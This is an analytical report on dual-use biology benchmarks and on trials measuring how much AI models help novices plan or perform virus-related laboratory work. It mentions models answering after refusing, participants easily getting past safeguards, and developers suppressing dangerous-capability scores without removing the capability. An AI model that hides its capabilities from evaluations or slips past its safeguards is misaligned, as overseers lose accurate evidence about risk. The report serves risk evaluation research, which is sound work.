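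LAB-Bench saturated even faster. When FutureHouse released it in 2024, every model it tested was far behind humans, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet narrowly beat them on one measure of reading tables. By June 2025, Ho and Berg considered both LAB-Bench and WMDP largely saturated. Part of the early gap arose because FutureHouse let its human participants use databases and other tools but tested the models without any. It predicted that models with the right tools would do much better.

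The VCT has remained useful for comparing models for longer, but from the start it left little room to compare them with human experts. When SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published it in April 2025, GPT-4o had already outscored 53% of the experts and o3 had outscored 95%. Claude Opus 4.5 later scored 48% on the test, according to *Biological weapons development* on the tracking site TakeOverBench. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off. The model scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test and every other model SecureBio had tried.

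| Test | Published | Expert average | Model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | March 2024 | 60% | about 87% (o1) |
| WMDP, chemistry | March 2024 | 43.3% | 79.4% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| LAB-Bench, ProtocolQA | 2024 | 79% | 78% (o3) |
| VCT | April 2025 | 22.1% | 52.0% (GPT-5.5) |

A score of 52% leaves plenty of room for better models to improve. But once a model has beaten every expert, there are no higher human scores to compare it with. A rise from 52% to 70% would show that a model had improved, but not what level of human expertise in virology the new score corresponded to.

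The difficult tasks in these benchmarks are still informative. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory, the statistical approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, to test which tasks still distinguish between models, and found that many no longer do. Recent progress is concentrated in a smaller group of difficult tasks, which in theory are also the ones relevant to real-world risk. An average over the whole test would understate that progress because it includes questions that nearly every model gets right.

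### Why a low score is more informative than a high one

Ho and Berg conclude that a model that scores poorly on these benchmarks probably adds little biological risk, but that good scores are highly ambiguous. Li and colleagues had made the same point about WMDP. A model that scores badly probably lacks the knowledge to help, but one that scores well may still be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon.

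This follows because a condition can be necessary for an outcome without being sufficient to guarantee it. Suppose a model must know basic virology to give a novice serious help with a virus. We can then rule out a model that lacks this knowledge, but we can't conclude that a model with it could give serious help, because that may also require good judgment, clear teaching and a user who has a laboratory.

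Test scores provide probabilistic evidence. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model could give a novice serious help. Of the models that could give such help, 98% would score high on a test, as would 70% of the models that couldn't. By Bayes' rule, a low score reduces the chance from 20% to 1.6%, while a high score raises it only to 26%. A high score becomes weaker evidence as the test saturates. If 95% of the models that couldn't give such help also scored high, a high score would raise the chance only from 20% to 20.5%.

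A low score gives no reassurance if dangerous models get one as often as harmless models do. In the same example, suppose that 30% of the harmless models scored low, and that refusals or a careless set-up gave low scores to 30% of the dangerous models too. A low score would then leave the evaluator's estimate at 20%.

Refusals made scores hard to interpret on SecureBio's newer test about pathogens of particular concern. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions. Its score is below 10% if refusals count as wrong answers, but on the questions it answered, it scored above GPT-5.5's 64.7%. Neither figure is a good measure of its knowledge, since the few questions it answered may have been unusually easy or harmless. SecureBio also saw GPT-5.5 refuse a task and then submit a partly correct answer, so a high refusal rate doesn't guarantee that a user gets nothing useful.

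Unlearning also makes WMDP scores harder to interpret. If a developer trains a model to do badly on WMDP, the low score partly reflects that training, and the model could retain similar knowledge that the questions don't cover. Li and colleagues tested their unlearning method against attempts to recover the removed knowledge and report that it held up. Still, a low score after unlearning is weaker evidence that a model lacks hazardous knowledge than the same score from a model whose developer never used the test as a target.

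A model may not need a high VCT score to help someone cause serious harm. Working virologists average 22.1% on the test, and AI Frontiers warns that a company could set its threshold for concern above their level, even though their skills are enough to cause serious harm. A model that scores 25% might likewise give a novice useful advice on some problems. A score somewhat below those of today's leading models would therefore not be reassuring, though a score near zero would be.

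FutureHouse called human-level performance across LAB-Bench, its own benchmark, necessary but not sufficient for a valuable research assistant. It made an exception for the cloning problems, on which it thought high accuracy was probably sufficient. That exception is open to doubt. FutureHouse reported that some models beat chance on these problems by skipping the hard ones and guessing at the easy ones. Many human participants didn't think the problems were worth their time, which may have made the human baseline too low. Even if FutureHouse is right, the assistant's value would be to a trained molecular biologist, who can spot a bad suggestion and carry out a good one.

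### Disagreement over high scores on the VCT

AI Frontiers draws a much stronger conclusion from the VCT. It treats the test as a reasonable proxy for useful virology skill, and argues that public access to such models raises biological risk "by orders of magnitude". On its account, the risk depends on how many people have the skill to make a weapon, how many of them want to, and how much harm the weapon would do. Top virology programmes have produced a few hundred virologists, whereas hundreds of millions of people can use a chatbot.

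The multiplication assumes that a model's skill passes to everyone who uses it. A person who asks a chatbot about a failed experiment needed equipment, materials and some manual ability to run it. AI Frontiers itself says that no freely available model could create and release a lethal virus for a user with no expertise. If most users lack something else the project needs, the number of capable people grows far less than the number of users.

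Ho and Berg find the VCT considerably more informative than WMDP or LAB-Bench because it is difficult and deals with tacit knowledge. They think that when a model scores higher than experts do, this lends some support to the claim that models could help amateurs, but they are reluctant to infer uplift from multiple-choice questions.

Ho and Berg also consider two objections from sceptics that the developers' tests barely address: that making a weapon depends on physical skill learned by practice, and that it takes a well-equipped virology laboratory, which is expensive to set up and hard to obtain unnoticed. They think people may overstate both, because experts discussing synthetic viruses don't treat physical skill as more important than other barriers, and quite a few people already have access to a laboratory. These replies weaken the objections more for trained biologists than for complete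 beginners.

Developers' other tests did little to settle the matter, because outsiders couldn't tell what many of them measured. In a trial for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set one threshold at five times the score of people with only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so meeting the threshold would require 125%, as Ho and Berg point out. Anthropic had not said whether scores could exceed 100%.

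Ho and Berg conclude that the tests as a whole gave no strong evidence that chat models enable amateurs to make biological weapons, mainly because the tests showed so little either way. They still think Anthropic was largely justified in adding precautions for Claude Opus 4, since it could not rule out the danger.

### Benchmarks in a hierarchy of evidence

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* responds to critics who say that benchmarks don't measure the bottlenecks real attackers face. SecureBio accepts much of the criticism, but says that benchmarks were never meant to settle the question alone. It ranks four kinds of evidence:

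1. Theoretical arguments, such as reasoning from past weapons programmes or interviews with experts. They are cheap and drew the first researchers and funding into the field, but they don't persuade sceptics.
2. Tests run on a computer, from multiple-choice questions to long tasks in a simulated research environment.
3. Trials that measure whether people with AI help do better in a real laboratory.
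4. Actual attacks or near misses, which SecureBio hopes never to see. Even then, investigators would struggle to prove that the attacker would have failed without AI.

SecureBio defends benchmarks largely on cost and speed. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and far less to run on each new model. A large enough laboratory trial costs millions, and researchers might manage one a year. SecureBio compares benchmarks to test-tube studies in drug development, which come between theory and clinical trials. It argues that anyone who rejects benchmarks altogether is demanding a quality of evidence that nobody can produce as quickly as new models are released.

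The cost argument is persuasive, but it doesn't show that benchmarks are accurate. SecureBio builds and runs such tests, so it has an interest in their reputation, yet it lists their weaknesses at length. Models may have seen the answers in training. A determined user may get more out of a model than the evaluators did, and a developer could suppress scores on a dangerous-capability test without removing the capability. SecureBio also says the link between benchmark performance and potential harm is poorly understood.

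SecureBio considers ruling out danger one of the main uses of a benchmark, and says that wrongly clearing a dangerous model would be far worse than wrongly flagging a harmless one. The older question sets can now rule out danger only in weaker models, so evaluators need newer, harder tests for the leading ones.

For models that score high, SecureBio proposes looking for "correlates of uplift". The name comes from vaccine research, where doctors use measurements such as antibody levels to estimate whether a vaccine protects people. Researchers would record how participants in a laboratory trial used a model and where its advice helped or failed. They would then check whether a benchmark covering the same laboratory method shows the same strengths and weaknesses. If it does, evaluators could run the benchmark on the next model without repeating the trial.

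SecureBio's approach is close to Vaccaro and colleagues' plan to predict uplift from benchmark scores, but it would examine individual mistakes as well as total scores. That is sensible because there are so few trials. SecureBio counts only one laboratory trial so far as large enough, and one trial isn't enough to estimate how uplift varies with scores. Researchers can still use conversation logs from one trial to see which of the model's mistakes held participants back, though not how much a participant would have gained if a newer model had avoided them, because that person might have failed at the next step.

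### Newer tests of judgment and raw data

DualChem is meant to measure how models handle ambiguous requests in chemistry. Scale AI, a company that builds data sets and tests for AI, released it in October 2026 with the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the U.S. AI Safety Institute at NIST. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, its 600 questions cover subjects such as molecular design and synthesis and require knowledge that could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 leading models. They typically got about half of the questions right, and the best got about 67%.

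WMDP tests only whether a model knows an answer, while DualChem also tests whether the model recognises a risky question and how it responds. The models' judgments of severity often differed from the experts', and the models answered most of the questions they flagged as dual-use. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. They also kept the questions private, so models are less likely to have learned the answers in training.

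Madhu Sehwag, the research lead at Scale, told FedScoop that the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model. But the reported figures are scores for models alone, so they do not measure uplift. A score for trained chemists would at least make the results easier to interpret, since 67% would mean something different if chemists scored 40% than if they scored 90%.

OpenAI has focused on the everyday work of research. Its *Introducing LifeSciBench* (June 2026) criticised existing life-science tests for covering narrow fields or isolated skills, and noted that researchers have to reconcile conflicting results and decide what to do next on incomplete evidence.

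In November 2026 OpenAI followed this with BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks in which an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to work through a series of steps) interprets raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that ordinary laboratory work produces failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Scientists choose clear charts and images for their papers, so tests built from published figures may miss this difficulty. That criticism probably applies to LAB-Bench's questions on scientific figures.

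Raw data also gives the agent less help than a VCT question does, because nobody has picked out the relevant details first. But somebody still had to run the experiment and record the results, and BioBasicsBench doesn't test whether a novice could produce usable data or follow the agent's advice afterwards. Its tasks are also routine and not designed around a particular threat, so a high score would show that an agent is generally useful in a laboratory, but would be little evidence of whether it could help with the step that limits a weapons project.

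Choosing the next experiment may be harder for models than interpreting the results of the last one. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a start-up's test unrelated to FutureHouse's, has 20 tasks built from real records in drug discovery and genomics. Each agent received the records that existed when the laboratory faced a decision, then had to commit to a next step. Graders checked its answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, although both are newer than the models that had saturated the older question sets.

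The agents usually interpreted the earlier experiments well but rarely picked the right next one. When given one-sentence hints, they showed that they had the necessary knowledge. An experienced biologist could give such a hint without much thought, and a novice probably couldn't, so the same model may be far more useful to the biologist. The evidence is limited because there are only 20 tasks and each agent tried each task once. An agent would also lose marks for a sound plan that differed from the laboratory's.

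Developers' own tests have moved in the same direction. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics and asked the model how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. Because the results were unpublished, the model could not have read the answers in a paper. In another test, an outside company had GPT-6.2 Astra plan and run several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms and recover from its own mistakes without further guidance.

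The simulated work is much closer to a real project than a multiple-choice question is. But the simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, so it does not address the sceptics' objection about access to a laboratory. The model also worked alone, so the simulation did not compare people with and without AI. OpenAI said it did not yet have a threshold for results that would indicate worrying uplift.

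## Trials of novices working on screen

In human uplift studies, researchers give some participants an AI model and others only ordinary tools such as web search, then compare how they perform on the same task. Benchmarks don't include this comparison. Most of these studies take place entirely on a computer. Participants answer questions or write plans, so researchers can study dangerous subjects without anyone handling dangerous material.

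### How an uplift study works

The participants stand in for a particular kind of attacker, so researchers have to decide how much training to require. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) describe a large study of an unreleased model at Amazon in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). They wanted people who knew enough to act on a model's advice but too little to manage without it. For the biology part, participants had to have taken at least one college-level course in a relevant life science but not completed a degree in one.

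Researchers usually assign participants at random to work with or without a model. Random assignment balances ability and motivation on average, though the groups in a small study are often uneven. Alternatively, each person can do some tasks with a model and others without. This removes differences between people from the comparison, but participants may apply what they learned from the model to the tasks they do without it.

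Trials also have time limits that affect the result, whereas a real attacker could spend months on the task. A model can produce a usable answer in seconds, so a short limit favours participants who have a model. With more time, people using web search may catch up, or model users may pull further ahead by checking and revising their work.

Scoring multiple-choice tasks requires only an answer key, but plans and written procedures need expert graders, who should not know which participants had access to a model.

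The comparison group usually has the internet but no AI. That now takes some effort to arrange, because search engines put AI summaries above their results. Without AI, the group represents people using the internet of a few years ago. Researchers could instead give the comparison group an existing model. That design would measure the new model's marginal risk, but it would miss uplift that both models provide.

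Most published trials concern biology, but the method works in other fields. RAND, an American policy research organisation, ran a randomised trial of cyberattack skills with 157 participants for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* focuses on attackers below expert level, because researchers know little about how AI changes the risk from these attackers.

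### The first trials

In 2023, three small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to find out how someone might plan a biological attack. The researchers concluded that chatbots would make pandemic-capable agents widely accessible. But *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) points out that the exercise had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the students would have found the same information online without the chatbots.

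In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published a trial that included a control group with only internet access. RAND assigned 45 people in 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot from summer 2023. Experts scored how workable the plans were, and the scores did not differ significantly between teams with and without a chatbot (p = 0.64). If the chatbots had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance 64% of the time.

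OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and some in each group could also use GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, the biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than those without it. Neither difference was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons.

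*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, cites both trials as finding limited evidence that chatbots helped much more than the internet alone. That is a fair summary, but trials this small could have missed a large effect. If RAND's 15 teams were split evenly, a difference had to be about 1.6 standard deviations for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An effect of that size would put the average team with a chatbot above nearly 95% of the teams without one. For the same chance, OpenAI's trial, with 25 biologists in each condition, needed a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, and a larger one after the correction.

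Peppin and colleagues criticise the early studies for their small samples and limited range of expertise. They also note that the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in three of the four studies they reviewed. One of these was Anthropic's test of Claude 3, which reported "minor uplift" without enough detail to judge whether it was significant. None of the studies examined whether better access to information would help someone with the later stages of an attack, which require materials, a laboratory and practical skill.

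But Peppin and colleagues also conclude that the chatbots of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack. That conclusion is too strong given their own criticisms, because if the trials were too small and narrow to detect a meaningful effect, they can't show that there wasn't one. They are somewhat better evidence against a very large effect on planning, and only for models that are now several generations old.

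### The Scale AI and SecureBio trial

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer trial with stronger models, run jointly by Scale AI and SecureBio. Participants worked on eight sets of biology tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, with time limits from an hour and a half per question to 13 hours for the longest exercise.

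Ten of the novices, mostly with backgrounds in the humanities and social sciences, answered questions from six of the task sets over two months, alternating between using models and not using them. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long coding or design task, either with models or without.

Participants in the model condition could consult several models and compare their answers. The models included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from partway through the study, Claude Opus 4. Once an hour, they could also request a research report from Gemini Deep Research, a tool that searches the web. Every 30 minutes, participants in both conditions recorded their best answer so far and how confident they were in it.

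Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but the interval is for an odds ratio, and the 4.16 appears to be one too. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is a risk ratio of about 3.5 and an absolute gain of about 12 percentage points. Multiplying the odds at 5% accuracy by 4.16 gives an accuracy of 18%, close to the reported figure, whereas multiplying 5% itself by 4.16 gives 21%. With the baseline held at 5%, the ends of the interval correspond to accuracies of 12% and 27%.

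The gain varied widely between tasks:

| Task set | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Coding task on DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Long-Form Virology was the only one of the eight sets on which novices with models did not do better than novices without them. It was the longest, with six design problems that participants solved in sequence. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models made no difference because everyone received the key scientific paper at the start. If so, much of the models' value on other tasks may have come from finding and explaining the right source. But only about 15 people did this exercise, so a moderate effect in either direction could have gone undetected.

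Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four task sets with expert results, including the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts scored 22.2%. The comparison favors the novices, because they had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts had only 15 to 30. But extra time alone doesn't explain the novices' scores, since novices without models had the same 90 minutes and got only about 5% of questions right.

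The models also made participants more confident, often wrongly. Participants with models were right about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% certain, compared with about 35% for those without. On a project with many steps, someone who acted on every answer they felt certain of would soon make a serious mistake.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models' safeguards hardly hindered anyone, because 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. This is weaker evidence than a direct test, since participants may not have mentioned every refusal and many of the questions were about ordinary laboratory problems. When the researchers gave the Long-Form Virology tasks to four models without a human user, two refused most or all of the requests.

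### Why models alone often did better

On most of the task sets with data for both, the best model working alone scored higher than novices who had models to help them.

| Task set | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% on average |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best |

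The novices could have submitted a model's answer unchanged, so their lower scores must come partly from choosing the wrong model or overruling a correct answer. About 83% tried to verify what the models told them, but a novice may not know enough biology to tell a good answer from a bad one. About half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

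A simple formula shows how this affects the results. Let m be the share of questions the model gets right, n the share the novice would get right alone, and d the share on which the novice accepts the model's answer. If the novice can't tell when the model is right, then

expected score = d × m + (1 − d) × n

Suppose the model answers 50% of questions correctly (m), the novice alone answers 5% correctly (n), and the novice accepts the model's answers 50% of the time (d). The novice then scores 27.5%. A better model that answered 70% correctly would raise the novice's score to 37.5%, a gain of 10 percentage points compared with the model's 20. If the novice kept the old model but learned to accept its answers 90% of the time, the novice's score would be 45.5%.

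A benchmark score obtained without a human user can overstate what novices currently achieve with a model. Novices' results could also improve considerably as people learn to use existing models better. Evaluators who repeat only the model-alone test would miss that improvement.

The model-alone score is still a useful estimate of what a fully trusting user would get, if that user can describe the problem as clearly as the question writers did. In a real project, either the user or the model could be the main limitation, and neither score in the table shows which.

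Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, is the main exception. Zhang and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that conversation between a person and a model is especially valuable on open-ended tasks. Other explanations are possible. The models working alone answered from a single prompt, whereas the novices had hours, several models and the web. A few participants also found some of the exact questions online, so the researchers stopped collecting data for that set early. The study included only 18 questions from the exam and assigned one participant to each.

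### How far the result generalises

The ten non-technical participants produced most of the data. They made nearly 400 attempts, or about 40 each, judging by the number of people assigned to each question. Everyone worked both with and without models, so the results are good evidence that the models helped these ten people. They are much weaker evidence about novices in general, because more answers from the same people don't make the group more typical. Some participants also had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts.

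Participants knew whether they had a model, as there is no placebo for a chatbot. Someone facing a hard virology question with only a search engine may expect to fail and so try less hard. The researchers paid an hourly rate to most of the people answering the written questions, with no bonus for good results, which they say gave the comparison group little reason to use AI secretly. It also gave that group little reason to persist, and its members could stop once they felt they were making no progress. A determined attacker might get more out of the internet than the comparison group did, in which case the measured uplift is too high.

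The change in available models probably matters less. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect on the results. But all the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the trial does not directly measure what people could do with current ones.

The most important limit is that nobody had to do any physical work. In a laboratory trial with models from the same period, novices gained much less.

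### The UK study of written protocols

The UK AI Security Institute gave novices a task closer to real laboratory work, which was to write a protocol for recovering a virus, or producing live virus from its genetic material. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, people using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as people with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

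Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely". That would be right only if hardly anyone in the internet-only group had succeeded. The risk ratio depends on p₀, the share of that group who wrote a feasible protocol:

risk ratio = odds ratio / (1 − p₀ + p₀ × odds ratio)

The headline result gives the odds ratio without the baseline, p₀. The table shows what that ratio would mean for four possible values of p₀. The ranges in the last column come from the ends of the confidence interval.

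| Internet-only success rate | Success rate with a model | Risk ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 | 2.8 to 7.4 |
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 | 2.6 to 5.9 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 | 2.1 to 3.3 |
| 40% | 76% | 1.9 | 1.6 to 2.1 |

The model makes a substantial difference at every baseline in the table. But the absolute gain ranges from 3.5 percentage points in the first row to 36 in the last, even though the risk ratio is highest in the first row. Anyone estimating how many more people could write such a protocol would need the actual success rates.

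UK AISI scores protocols on a ten-point scale, on which any score below five means that at least one essential component is missing. To check the scale, it arranged laboratory tests of selected protocols. The 4.7 figure refers to the protocols the novices wrote. Transformer's article describes the capability itself as tested in a laboratory, which could give the impression that the novices did the laboratory work.

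Models can write such protocols by themselves. UK AISI found the first feasible ones in late 2024 and says a model can produce a detailed protocol in seconds, compared with several hours for a human expert. A novice in this study could therefore have succeeded by submitting the model's text without understanding it. That still counts as uplift in writing protocols, but the novice would have difficulty noticing a mistake or adapting the procedure when it failed.

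### Trials of attack planning

In its 2025 trial for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic tested whether novices wrote better plans for acquiring a biological weapon with the internet and a Claude model than with the internet alone. Each condition had 8 to 10 participants. According to Gupta and colleagues, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet-only group, and those with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, scored 1.70 times as high. The trial contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Opus 4.

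The internet-only group scored 25%, so these ratios correspond to scores of about 63% for Opus 4 and 42% for Sonnet 4. Ho and Berg criticised Anthropic for not explaining its scale or its threshold of a fivefold increase. If the maximum score was 100%, even perfect plans from every participant would have produced only a fourfold increase.

The model closed about half of the gap between the internet-only score and the 100% that a perfect plan would receive. The result may look more reassuring as a ratio, because 2.53 is about half of five. Neither figure measures how much more likely the plan was to work, since a plan can have a high average score and still fail because of one error.

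With so few participants, the scores are also imprecise. Suppose each condition had nine people and individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The 95% margin of error on the difference between two conditions would then be about 20 points. The 38-point gain from Opus 4 would be clear, but the 21-point gap between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 would be barely distinguishable from chance.

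The Amazon study was much larger, with 527 participants across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. In each field, one group planned an attack with the internet alone and another with the model. A third group planned without the model for six hours on the first day, then revised their plans with it for four hours on the second. Gupta and colleagues could therefore measure how much the model helped people write a plan from scratch and how much it helped them improve an existing one.

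At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or security scored every plan without being told whether the participant had used the model. They rated each stage as if the earlier ones had succeeded, as multiplying the probabilities along a threat pathway requires. The model counted as providing material uplift only if at least one measure improved significantly, by at least a tenth of its scale, in both new and revised plans.

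Only the radiological plans met that standard. Gupta and colleagues report that further training and filtering brought the model below it before wider release. Graders rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 19% of the model-assisted plans in biology and 69% of those in chemistry, but biology showed the least uplift of the four fields and chemistry showed no material uplift. Expert-level instruction evidently did not make the plans much better. The differences between fields are also a problem for anyone relying on general benchmarks, because the same model, with the same general score, gave material uplift in only one of the four.

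The model may have had some effect in biology even though the trial found no material uplift. The rule does not count a significant improvement as material if it is less than a tenth of the scale, or any improvement that appears in only one of the two comparisons. With 49 people planning from scratch with the model and 90 without it, the smallest difference the biology trial could reliably detect was about half a standard deviation, or more after correction for multiple comparisons. The trial was far more sensitive than RAND's, but it could still have missed a smaller effect.

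The results for revised plans are harder to interpret because participants had both the model and four more hours. No group spent a second day revising without the model, so the extra time could explain some of any improvement. Graders may also have guessed who had used the model. Facilitators removed remarks that gave it away and participants wrote in a set format, but Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models wrote longer answers with more step-by-step lists.

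The most basic limitation, which Gupta and colleagues consider unavoidable, is that nobody could carry out the plans, so the graders had to estimate whether each stage would have worked.

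## The 2025 laboratory trial and its reanalysis

In a laboratory, evaluators can test what participants produce instead of judging a plan. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks modelled on the production of a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The few earlier hands-on studies were short or had ten participants or fewer. Models were already beating virologists on written tests, but as METR (2026) notes, it was unclear how much that would help a novice in a real laboratory.

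### How the trial worked

Active Site recruited adults from the Boston area who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the trial's main laboratory methods. Most were undergraduates, and about half were studying a biological science. Many knew more biology than an average member of the public.

All participants first had four hours of training in how to use AI models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. After that, they came to the laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

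The first group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to block hazardous requests, so the trial tested what the models could contribute rather than what an ordinary customer would get. For the other group, Active Site blocked every AI tool it knew of, including the summaries in search results. Four of the 76 people in this group admitted to occasionally using AI, and excluding them did not change any conclusion.

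The trial had five tasks. Hong and colleagues treated three as the core: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus that cannot replicate by itself. The other two were a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid and a final exercise in measuring RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a procedure, work out how to use the equipment and pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked, and the staff who tested their samples did not know which group each came from.

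The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to acquire anything. They did the tasks separately instead of using the product of one in the next, and the DNA task was simpler than much real DNA work. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* adds that biologists generally consider the virus easier to build than influenza.

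### Completion of the core tasks

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

| Task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
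| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

As Active Site points out, one or two lucky participants could swing the main result. If two more participants with access to models had succeeded, the risk ratio would have been 1.18.

Success was also correlated across tasks. Participants had to grow cells successfully before they could attempt the virus task, so completing the core meant succeeding at both the virus and DNA tasks. If success at these two tasks had been independent, 2.8% of the group with models and 2.2% of the internet group would have completed both. The actual shares were about two and three times as high, respectively, which suggests that a few able or persistent people did well at everything. Only nine people in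 the whole trial completed both tasks, so the result depends heavily on how random assignment happened to divide them between the groups.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

Like the early on-screen trials, this one was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Suppose that models really double the completion rate, from p₀ = 6.6% to p₁ = 13.2%. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

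n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the effect (80% power). The terms in square brackets measure how much the two success rates vary by chance. With these rates, the formula gives about 320 people per group, roughly four times as many as the trial had. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement and needs fewer people, but it would still have required about 250 per group.

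By the same formula, the trial, with 77 people per group, had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if models raised the completion rate to about 22%, more than three times the baseline. Hong and colleagues similarly estimate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 (here a completion rate of about 12%, roughly double the baseline) and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3 (a rate of about 17%).

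The trial was planned with reasonable care. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks, and about 75 people per group would have given 90% power to detect a gap that wide. Outside experts and experienced forecasters also predicted higher rates (12% and 27%) than the trial found. The work proved much harder for novices than almost everyone expected, and the low success rates in both groups leave little information for comparing them.

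The result is much stronger evidence against a very large effect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. A fivefold uplift would mean that about a third of the people with models completed the core tasks. The upper end of the 2025 interval is well below that, so the models of the time almost certainly did not have that effect under these conditions.

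### Signs of a modest benefit

Because the main comparison rested on nine successes, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks. They used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates a separate effect for each task but uses results from the other tasks to inform each estimate. It also accounts for differences in skill between participants. For a typical task, they estimated a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI models helped at all.

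This is probably the best single estimate from the trial, but Hong and colleagues added the analysis after low completion rates had left the planned one with too little statistical power. It also assumes that the tasks are similar enough for results on one to inform estimates for the others, which is questionable because models appeared to help with growing cells but not with assembling DNA.

Hong and colleagues say the interval probably rules out an average effect above 2.6-fold. That limit applies to a single task, but a threat pathway has many, so modest effects on each task could produce a larger effect on a long project. For example, someone who was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at each of three successive tasks would be 2.9 times as likely to complete all three. There is no sign that the gains multiplied in this trial, as the same analysis gives a risk ratio of only 1.32 for the core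 sequence (0.69 to 2.35).

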